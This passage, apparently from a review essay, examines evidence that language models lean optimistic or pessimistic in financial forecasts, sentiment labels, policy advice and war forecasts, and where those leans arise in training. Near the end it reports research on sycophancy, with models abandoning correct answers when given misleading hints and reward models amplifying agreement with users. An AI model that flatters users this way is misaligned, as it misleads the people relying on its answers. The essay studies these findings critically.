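A model can predict more gains than occur without being too optimistic. If a stock has a 54% chance of rising and nothing else is known, the best guess is that it will rise. An unbiased forecaster would therefore predict a gain every time.

That defence is weak here because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on the forecast date supported the stock's later move. So in nearly half the tasks the evidence pointed to a fall, and the models still predicted a gain in about 40% of those. The selection also makes the models look much more accurate than they would be on ordinary stocks. Only 130 of the 412 candidate tasks in the last test period met the condition, and every model scored lower on the full set.

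A typical forecast was also only 37% to 44% as large as the move that followed. Guo and colleagues count this as a weakness, although a sound forecast of an average return should be smaller than a typical move. For example, a stock that is equally likely to gain 5% or lose 3% has an expected return of 1%, which is smaller than either move. Small forecasts also limit the harm from the lean toward predicting gains. A model can predict far too many gains and still overestimate the average return by very little. Guo and colleagues don't report the average signed error, which would show whether that happened here.

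#### Buy and Sell calls

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. About 98% of Claude's calls were Buys, compared with 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's. Over the following month or so, stocks rose in 53% of cases when the market had recently been rising and in 62% when it had recently fallen.

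These percentages don't show what probabilities the models would have given, because buying every time is the right choice if each stock is slightly more likely to rise than fall. Zhang also leaves out Holds, so a model that answers "hold" whenever it is uncertain will seem more bullish than one that answers "sell". Zhang's own manual calls were the most bullish of all, with 830 Buys and three Sells.

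A Buy from these models contains little information. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all chose Buy in at least 95% of cases, and the accuracy of those calls mostly followed the market. Between 7 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq-100 index fell by 19.7% and Nvidia by 47.1%. Claude's share of Buys stayed high throughout, while DeepSeek's fell. A sell-off like this provides little more evidence of a model's optimism or pessimism than a single unexpected bad outcome would.

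Models may also pick up optimism from human analysts. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models' investment ratings followed analysts' ratings, especially when the analysts' ratings were in the prompt. According to research that Zhang cites, analysts sometimes publish optimistic recommendations while giving fund managers more accurate information.

A preference for particular companies is a separate problem. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that investors who followed one model's stock recommendations would have put almost a third of their money into Apple. A model could do this because Apple is familiar, without overestimating the return on Apple's shares. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites a study in which models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent trends. So a model that extrapolates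 recent trends in its numerical forecasts may not do so in its investment advice.

### The tone of financial news

Financial firms also use models to label text as positive, neutral or negative for a company. The net tone of a set of sentences is the percentage labelled positive minus the percentage labelled negative. Researchers usually judge a model by its accuracy, which doesn't show whether its mistakes raise or lower the net tone.

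In an invented set of 1,000 sentences, 250 are positive, 150 negative and 600 neutral. Two models each mislabel 80 of the neutral sentences. The first labels 60 of those 80 positive and 20 negative, and the second labels 40 positive and 40 negative.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Accuracy | Net tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 250 | 600 | 150 | 100% | +10 |
| First model | 310 | 520 | 170 | 92% | +14 |
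| Second model | 290 | 520 | 190 | 92% | +10 |

Both models are 92% accurate, but only the first makes the news look better than it is. If a fund replaced the second model with the first, its measure of net tone would rise by four points, even if companies had reported nothing new.

Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested three OpenAI models on Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from financial news that people had labelled as 28% positive, 12% negative and 59% neutral. The models' most common error was labelling a neutral sentence positive. GPT-4o did this with 12% to 14% of neutral sentences, and o3-mini with 22% to 26%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 14% to about 20% when the prompt told it to reason first. If a model labelled 12% of the neutral sentences positive and made no other errors, the net tone (the positive share minus the negative share) would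 rise by about seven points.

These errors are measured against human opinion, and the annotators often disagreed. For 627 sentences, no more than 65% of them chose the same label. They were supposed to judge how a sentence would affect the share price in the short term, but the labels don't use actual prices. A model could therefore label a sentence more optimistically than the annotators did and still predict the market's reaction better.

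Neutral text is difficult for other models too. *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025) found that models usually misclassified neutral samples unless the prompt contained labelled examples.

Current models make fewer mistakes on this test. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna labelled 96% of 1,000 PhraseBank sentences correctly. Liu and colleagues don't report the direction of the 40 errors, but so few can't change the net tone much. It would rise by four points if all 40 were neutral sentences labelled positive, or by eight if they were all negative sentences labelled positive. On a set of news headlines, however, GPT-6 Luna was only 65% accurate, so its errors there could produce a large bias.

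Reading the tone correctly didn't help GPT-6 Luna predict what happened next. Its forecasts of share-price movements from social-media posts were close to chance. It did only slightly better when predicting from transcripts of companies' calls with investors whether their next earnings would beat analysts' estimates. Companies beat the estimates about 85% of the time in that data, so a model that gave each of them an 80% chance would be too pessimistic, even though 80% sounds optimistic.

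#### When there is no neutral option

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemma-2-9B to label 2.1 million news alerts about individual US-listed companies. The model had to choose between a positive and a negative effect on the share price, and it chose positive for 67.6% of the alerts.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues describe this as optimism, but the share of alerts labeled positive doesn't establish it alone. Good news might have been more common than bad, and a model that can't answer "neutral" has to label routine announcements positive or negative. Stock prices provide somewhat better evidence. When the researchers adjusted the model internally so that it called fewer alerts positive, the alerts that remained positive had higher average returns, and a trading strategy based on the labels did slightly better for its level of risk.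 This suggests the original threshold for good news was a little too low.

#### Summaries of company reports

A summary can also make a company look better by leaving out bad news, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Researchers could use the net-tone calculation to compare the summary with the original report, which would help detect this. They have often studied other properties of summaries instead. Vamvourellis and Mehta, for example, cite a study that found ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures informative and consistent with market reactions. Summaries can have both of these properties and still be too positive on average.

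### American and Chinese models on Chinese companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Given only a company's name and ticker symbol, each model forecast the share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after its training data ended, and wrote a short description of the business.

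ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than the other model's. Its earnings forecasts were also higher, and its descriptions used more positive language. Cao and colleagues focus on the gap between the two models, but their averages also show roughly how far too high or too low each model's forecasts were.

| | ChatGPT 4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share price (yuan) | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
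| Average earnings per share (yuan) | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

DeepSeek's price forecasts had almost no optimistic or pessimistic bias, while ChatGPT's were about 2.7 yuan too high on average. Both models overestimated earnings. DeepSeek's price forecasts were still far from accurate. In a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Bohui Zhang (2026) calculates that they missed by an average of 8.83 yuan, nearly half the average share price. The same calculation for earnings gives an average miss of about 2.7 yuan, more than four times the average actual earnings. A few extreme values probably dominate that figure, so the earnings results deserve less weight.

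All the forecasts were for the same day, so different market movements in late 2024 would have changed every signed error in the table. If Chinese shares had ended the year 14% higher, ChatGPT would have seemed unbiased and DeepSeek pessimistic. The gap between the two models' forecasts doesn't depend on actual prices.

#### Missing news

Cao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT was more optimistic because it had seen less Chinese news. In the two years before the models' training data ended, Chinese media published about 27 articles on the average company, compared with fewer than two in US media. The Chinese coverage was also more negative.

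If nearly all the bad news about a company had appeared only in Chinese media, ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. If nearly all the good news had appeared only there, ChatGPT's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower. The direction of the gap depended on whether the missing news was good or bad, which a general preference for good outcomes wouldn't explain.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek summaries of Chinese news articles about each company. ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant. Giving the models web search instead reduced the price gap by 78%. The models also did not differ significantly on 5,844 US companies, which English-language media cover well.

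Missing news may explain only part of the price gap. Asking the questions in Mandarin reduced it by about a third, though this gave the models no new facts about the companies. Using Mandarin may have helped ChatGPT draw on Chinese text from its training data, or changed the answers for some other reason.

In another test, the two models' forecasts for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names didn't differ significantly. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that Chinese names alone don't trigger the optimism. Bohui Zhang points out that it is odd for a model to forecast the share price of a company that doesn't exist. If models do this for invented companies, some of their forecasts for obscure real ones may also be based on few facts about the company.

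Bohui Zhang also notes that the main comparison used one model from each country, so it can't show that American models in general are more optimistic about China. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, was also more optimistic than DeepSeek, but it comes from the same company as ChatGPT 4.1.

The country also mattered in *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), which had 22 models judge whether financial claims were true, with the same claims placed in different scenarios. The models generally leaned negative when the scenario was set in mainland China or elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region, and positive when it was set in the United States. This is the opposite of ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese companies, but the two results are compatible, because a model can lean negative on claims set in China and still have missed the bad news about a particular Chinese company.

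### Forecasts that already know the outcome

Much of the research on financial forecasting uses backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. If a model was trained on text from 2024, its training data probably includes reports of Nvidia's rise. When a researcher gives it news from 2019 and asks where Nvidia's shares are heading, it may predict a large gain because that gain was in its training data. Economists call this look-ahead bias, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* finds that research on bias in financial models has mostly focused on it.

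In 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang reported that ChatGPT could predict daily share returns from news headlines. In the same year, Bybee had a model read old newspaper articles and form expectations about the economy, which resembled those of people in surveys. Both results could reflect good reading of the text, but either model could have had an unfair advantage if it had already learned what happened next.

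If a model remembers how things turned out, as with the old Metaculus questions in Spiro's test, its memory usually hides any optimistic or pessimistic bias in its forecasts. But memory can also make the forecasts too optimistic if the model remembers successful companies better than failed ones.

Removing company names and dates makes it harder for the model to recall a particular outcome. It also prevents distraction, where the model's general associations with a company affect how it interprets a piece of news. But the test then no longer measures how the model treats companies it can identify, and most investors would use it with the names included. Some data are also recognisable without a name. For instance, a monthly series for the S&P 500 that includes the crash of October 1987 may be easy to identify.

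Chen, Green and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on unnamed stocks from before and after its training data ended. It weighted the latest week's return about equally in both periods (23.3 before and 25.6 after), so memory of the outcomes can't explain its extrapolation.

Other researchers change the model instead of the data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites several projects, such as DatedGPT, that consider each text's publication date when training models. The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as Zhang did with daily calls.

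Guo and colleagues gave their models only prices and news from before each forecast date, but they couldn't remove what the models had learned in training. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 all came out between June and August 2026, after many of the outcomes were known. These three models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first test period to the last, while a simple rule that follows recent trends scored about the same throughout. Guo and colleagues also trained two models themselves, starting from versions released before the test began, and those lost only two or three points.

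We would expect that pattern if the newer models had memorized some of the earlier outcomes. If they had, their lean toward predicting gains is probably stronger in their other forecasts than in the overall figures. On tasks where a model has memorized the answer, it predicts gains about as often as they happened, which was around half the time. To reach 69% overall, it must have predicted gains more often than that on the other tasks.

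## Does the direction change with the subject and the kind of advice?

Most tests of bias cover one subject at a time, so they don't show whether a model that makes overly optimistic forecasts about companies would do the same for an army or a new law. Studies of climate policy, the war in Ukraine and the future of AI give a partial answer.

### Policies that already exist

Wynes, Shah and Milardović, of the University of Waterloo, tested whether chatbots favour whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. In one pair of prompts described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new idea, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer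 was considering repeal.

The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts per model, or 28,800 across six models. Another AI model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

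The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and about 34% of the time for new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

News reports differ on how many prompts this study used. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) gives 28,800, which covers only the policy dilemmas. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) gives nearly 55,000, which also includes questions about cars, recipes and home heating.

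DeWeerdt also writes that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course, but 7.5 is a ratio of odds. The rate of that advice roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. The odds calculated from those average rates (34 to 66 and 70 to 30) differ by a factor of only about 4.5. The published ratio is probably higher because it compares versions of the same dilemma, whereas the averages combine dilemmas that were easy for the models with ones that were hard.

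#### Why this is neither optimism nor pessimism

A model that was optimistic about a plan would back it whether it was new or already in place, and a pessimistic model would reject it in both cases. So the average of the two rates, 52%, reflects how much the models liked these plans overall. Half the difference between the rates, 18 points, measures how much the models favored whatever was already in place.

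Status quo bias is also different from correctly expecting little change. Most laws that exist today will still exist next month, so a forecaster who predicts this is usually right. But the staffer asked what to do, and the fact that a policy will probably survive isn't a reason to keep it.

Some preference for existing policies is sensible, because change costs money and people have adapted to the current rules, but it is unclear whether those costs could justify such a large gap. A model that accepted every plan below some cost limit would need a limit of about 34% for new plans and 70% for existing ones. People have the same bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an Irish experiment in which people gave a town layout that favoured walking and cycling a lower rating when they read that it was planned than when they read that it was already in place.

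In some of the prompts, a bias toward the word "no" could look like a preference for the status quo. A chatbot with this bias would answer "no" both to introducing the turbine pause and to repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study of moral dilemmas in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and also had a yes–no bias that people lacked. However, the University of Waterloo describes the policy question as whether to proceed with the plan. With that wording, a bias toward "no" would lower the rates for new and existing plans alike, so it couldn't explain the gap between them. Asking the same model both whether to keep a policy and whether to repeal it would show whether it favors the status quo or the word "no".

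#### Cars, recipes and heating

The evidence on household advice is weaker. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Someone with a charger at home also has a good reason to buy another electric car.

The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating advice, where 21% of suggestions were for heat pumps. But ScholarPeer notes that only the policy dilemmas varied the framing while keeping everything else the same. The bias may be weaker in recipes and heating advice than in policy dilemmas, or the tests may have been less able to detect it.

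Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people already buy them. Those rates would be too low as a forecast of new car sales, but they aren't necessarily wrong as advice, because the right car depends on the buyer. A preference for the status quo alone wouldn't explain them, since chatbots that copied current habits would recommend electric cars as often as people buy them.

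### Forecasts of captured territory

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 111 questions about the war in Ukraine from the prediction market Polymarket. Sixty-five were about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. On about eight dates per question, models forecast the market price six hours to seven days ahead.

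The researchers varied the information in the models' prompts. The simplest prompt gave an overview of the market and its current price. Others added a price chart or English-language news. A fuller prompt combined the chart and the news with a map of the front and traders' comments. The fullest added Ukrainian-language military sources, including daily reports from the General Staff and posts by military bloggers.

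The table shows by how many percentage points three models' seven-day forecasts of capture exceeded the later market price. The models' training data didn't include the outcomes. The figures for individual models are sums of the separate effects that Khandoga and colleagues report.

| Model | Overview and current price | Full English version | Ukrainian sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
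| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The English sources raised the forecasts by 1.4 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The Ukrainian sources lowered all three models' forecasts, but only by about 0.2 points on average. All the added Telegram channels were on Ukraine's side, so the drop may show only that a model moves toward the views of whoever wrote the text, whether or not those views are accurate.

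This lean is toward change, whereas the policy advice leaned toward keeping things as they were. The lean toward change is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, because capture is good news for one side and bad for the other.

#### How far from reality were the forecasts?

The table measures the models' errors against market prices. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", and prices overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points on average. The models' +2.0 is measured from those prices, so their forecasts were about 5.5 points too high. With English sources, the total would be about seven points. Khandoga and colleagues instead compare the +2.0 directly with the market's 3.5, as if the models had started out less biased than the market.

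Part of the initial +2.0 may arise because the market price of a city's capture drops as the deadline approaches if the city hasn't fallen. A forecast that the price will stay the same will then be too high a week later. The results fit this explanation, because the average error was −0.3 points six hours ahead and +2.0 points seven days ahead. But it can't explain why English sources raised the forecasts, since the later prices were the same regardless of which sources the model was given.

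Hedging could explain that rise. If the forecasts averaged about 10%, moving them 3.5% of the way toward 50% would add 1.4 points. Khandoga and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a place, but hedging makes capture look more likely under either wording, so this can't rule it out. The diplomatic questions provide some evidence against hedging. If the longer prompts alone made models less certain, adding English sources might have made those forecasts less accurate, but it didn't.

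Khandoga and colleagues also emphasize that when English sources moved a forecast toward capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. This held even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data included the outcomes, so they conclude that the error comes mainly from the text. But they compared this error rate with 50%, and in markets where most prices eventually fall to zero, random upward moves would be wrong more than half the time, even for a model trained on the outcomes. The signed shifts in the table are better evidence that the text matters.

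#### A small share of the error

Squared bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error. A bias of 3.4 points adds $3.4^2$, or about 11.6, to the squared error. If that is 5% of the total, the total is about 231, and a typical forecast misses the later price by about $\sqrt{231}$, or 15 points.

Removing the bias from such a model would reduce its typical miss by less than half a point. Most of the remaining error is the spread of the errors around their average, which includes unforeseeable price movements and noise in the model's answers. These shares are close to the 3% to 11% found for forecasts on Metaculus, where both the average errors and the total error were larger.

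### When news pushes the other way

Supplying news doesn't always push a forecast toward "yes". In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions about events in the first half of 2025, both without news and with up to ten news snippets.

In one example, a model correctly answered that the S&P 500 wouldn't be above 6,050 points on 13 June. After reading about record highs and analysts' targets, it changed its answer to "yes". Another model changed from "no" to "yes" on whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, because headlines described such an increase as likely. In both cases, the news was about a change that might happen.

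The third example went the other way. At first, a model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, a research training programme, would open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and opens registration months earlier, so the model changed its answer to "no". Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of mistake, so the cases don't show which direction is more common.

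The effect of news on accuracy varied by subject. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. On geopolitics, three of the four models became less accurate and GPT-5 stayed the same. With only 25 questions per subject, each question is worth four percentage points, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

Karkar and Chopra don't report signed errors, and their probability scores should be read with caution. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had always been on the same side of 50% as its yes-or-no answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34. Scoring a confident "no" as a high probability of "yes" would produce this kind of mismatch.

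Accurate news can still bias a forecast through what it emphasises. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* compares about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from UN climate reports, their public summaries and newspaper coverage. The summaries leaned toward the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further, although the claims stayed within the accepted scientific ranges. A model that relied on newspaper coverage could therefore expect worse damage than the full reports support. In the earlier study of Chinese companies, by contrast, negative Chinese coverage reduced ChatGPT's error by lowering its overly high price forecasts.

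### Hopes for artificial general intelligence

Models also express more hope than the public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI with human-level abilities across all subjects. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, tested seven models around New Year 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's Bard. Dolan (2026), in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*, reported the finding as recent research, but the tests are now nearly three years old.

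Their survey had 39 questions on topics such as excitement, trust, safety, jobs and the risk of AI dominance. Answers ran from 1 to 5, and a higher score meant a more positive attitude. The models' averages ranged from 3.32 for Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4, with an overall average of 3.77. The 337 people who took the survey averaged 2.97. They came from two university networks in Serbia and an international community of futurists, so they don't represent the general public.

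The gap of 0.8 points might partly reflect acquiescence, which would raise a model's score if most of the questions named something good.

Even a real difference in attitude wouldn't be an error, because nobody knows yet what effect AGI will have. Larger polls confirm that the public is wary. YouGov found that 43% of Britons thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. In the US, only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society (Novak, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*).

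Pew Research Center found that 84% of AI experts, but only 44% of the US public, expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. For school education, the figures were 61% and 24%. Whether a model looks optimistic or pessimistic on these subjects can therefore depend on which group it is compared with. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections, so a hopeful model would disagree with both groups.

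People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same harm, and *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models share this bias. A model could therefore be optimistic about AI in general and still judge a particular machine harshly.

### Overstated danger and cautious advice

Models may overstate the danger of climate change. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, found that they tended to exaggerate its effects compared with the expert consensus. Many of the outcomes are still decades away, so this is only a difference from expert opinion. The forecasts of captured territory are a firmer example of overstated danger, from the viewpoint of those who feared a Russian advance, because nearly all the deadlines passed without a capture.

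A model could overestimate a danger, such as the damage from climate change, and still advise against a new policy to prevent it. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes research in which chatbots preferred modest climate policies.

Medical advice can be cautious even when the estimate behind it is sound. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 5% chance that a patient is having a heart attack, and missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Going to hospital is then the better choice whenever the chance is above about 2%. If the model sends in 100 such patients, about 95 of them won't be having a heart attack. Judging the model by the number of unnecessary trips would make it look pessimistic, even though its probabilities are right.

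The same advice could come from a model that puts the chance at 15%, which is too pessimistic, or at 3%, which is too optimistic. To find the direction of the bias, researchers would have to ask the model for the probability and compare it with the later diagnoses. A prognosis, such as a patient's chance of living another five years, is easier to test because the model already gives a number.

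## Where do the leans come from?

A lean could enter at any stage of a language model's training. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they usually give it example conversations to imitate, then adjust it so that its answers earn a higher reward, which is often a score that predicts which answers people would prefer.

If a lean comes from the pretraining text, base models should already have it, and models from different companies should share it because they learn from much the same text. If it comes from post-training, a base model and its chat version should differ. If it comes specifically from the reward, it should grow during the last stage of training and change when the reward changes.

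### Does human writing explain them?

Dodds and colleagues reported in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014) that human writing uses more positive words than negative ones. A model that learns from such text might predict that things will go well. But positive words don't always describe good outcomes, since someone can write "I hope the bakery succeeds" about a bakery that later fails.

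Cho and Koshiyama argue that models don't inherit the way this positivity varies between languages, because average Skew differed by less than two points across six languages. But Skew measures acquiescence, so it would stay the same even if models were much more hopeful in one language than in another.

What people choose to write about may matter more for forecasts. Suppose 100 ministers are rumoured to be resigning and 20 do. Newspapers report all 20 resignations but mention only 20 of the 80 ministers who stay. A model that learned from those articles would put the chance of a resignation at 50% instead of 20%. Selective coverage like this would make models expect too much change, as they seemed to do in forecasting tournaments. It can't explain acquiescence, which raises the probability of both an event and its opposite. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require counting how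 often text covers events that happened and events that didn't.

#### Errors by topic

Spiro compared the average errors of three models with those of the Metaculus community on five topics. If models learned their biases from human writing, the models and the community should make their largest errors on the same topics. The table lists the errors in percentage points, starting with the topic where the models' forecasts were too high by the most.

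| Topic | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 | 16 | 8 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 31 | 15 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 | 34 | 6 |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 20 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 | 90 | 19 |

The correlation between the models' errors and people's errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited pre-existing human biases.

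Five topics are far too few to establish this. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least as strong as 0.87 would turn up about one time in 19 (p = 0.053), and one at least as strong as −0.28 about two times in three (p = 0.65). The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.99 for the earlier correlation and from −0.93 to 0.80 for the later one. They overlap so much that the correlation may not have changed, and Spiro's own test of the change gives p = 0.92.

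The result also depends heavily on the technology questions. Without them, the earlier correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.55. Only 16 of the early questions were about technology, so people's average error on that topic is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

Shared outcomes could also produce some of the resemblance, as they inflate the correlation between the models' own errors. Spiro uses one set of model errors for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions are early ones, so we would expect a closer match before ChatGPT than after. Spiro calls the analysis suggestive rather than conclusive. Even a solid match wouldn't show that the training text is the source, because people also write example conversations and rate answers in post-training.

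### Base models and their chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama gave the same 60 pairs of questions to eleven base models and their chat versions, ten times each. Both versions of a model share an architecture and pretraining text, so differences between them should come from post-training.

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
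| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

After post-training, skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The Qwen models didn't simply become more consistent, since Qwen3-4B's two answers added up to almost exactly 100% before post-training and about 85% after it.

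Some base models often failed to answer in the required format. The two Llama-3.1 base models gave readable answers only 58% to 63% of the time, and Mistral's only 11%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the missing answers would have to add up to about 135% per pair to cancel the whole change, which seems unlikely. For Mistral, about 105% would be enough, so we can learn almost nothing from the Mistral result. Base models also aren't trained to follow instructions, so some of their readable numbers may not be real attempts at a forecast.

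Cho and Koshiyama also calculate that if each pair were equally likely to move up or down, all five Qwen pairs would fall with probability 1/32, and all four Llama pairs would rise with probability 1/16. But these figures assume a direction predicted beforehand. The chance that all the pairs in a family move the same way, up or down, is twice as large.

Comparing the two families is more useful. All five falls were in Qwen models, and all four rises were in the other family. If five falls and four rises were assigned to the nine pairs at random, this split would occur only once in 126 times. But models from one company probably share much of their post-training, so the nine pairs may be little more than two independent observations, one per company.

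Post-training raised acquiescence, which is half the Skew score, by roughly 8 to 20 points in the Llama models and lowered it by 3 to 8 points in the Qwen models. This doesn't show whether the models became more hopeful. The midpoints of the paired answers would help, but Cho and Koshiyama don't report the averages needed to calculate them for these models.

The base models' scores don't point to a common origin in the training text either, since six were positive and five were negative. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the difference between the Qwen and Llama models comes from the companies' rewards, with Qwen's giving more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness.

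#### Following a hint

Sycophancy depends more clearly on post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were a user's opinion, and others were irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, or a made-up earlier reply from the model. The researchers counted how often a model that was right without the hint switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested.

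Llama-3.1-8B made this switch 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a chat model. The Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models had similar gaps. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 5,580 switches before post-training and about 3,680 after. Its developers used earlier chat models to filter its training text and write some of it, so the base model may have learned some chat behaviour from that text. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this explanation.

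For OLMo-2, they also tested versions saved between the training stages. The share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after it trained on example conversations, before any training on preferences. In this model, at least, a reward for pleasing people can't have caused most of the increase. The share also rose when the hints didn't come from the user, so the model may have become more responsive to everything in the prompt.

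Some of the mechanism behind sycophantic agreement is present before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found components that carry a stated opinion in both a base model and its chat version. The ten strongest in the chat model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Selecting the strongest components exaggerates the increase, which is about a third when estimated from a line fitted to all the early components.

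#### Generosity without post-training

The result is different for leniency. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models judge 1,099 research proposals taken from conference papers, with the results removed. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals whose papers had received low soundness scores from reviewers. Those reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the results, which might explain some of the disagreement. But the models also approved about 65% of the proposals that experts rejected without seeing any results.

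The Qwen3.5-35B base model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the sound ones, nearly the same as its chat version's 19.2% and 92.8%. Post-training therefore can't explain this model's lean toward favourable judgments. The base model could have learned it from human writing, or from text written by chat models if its training data included any, as Qwen2.5's did.

### How ratings can reward confidence and agreement

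Training on human ratings usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference can grow during this process. In the simplest case, a model can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the standard reward model gives it a score that is higher by

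$$d = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

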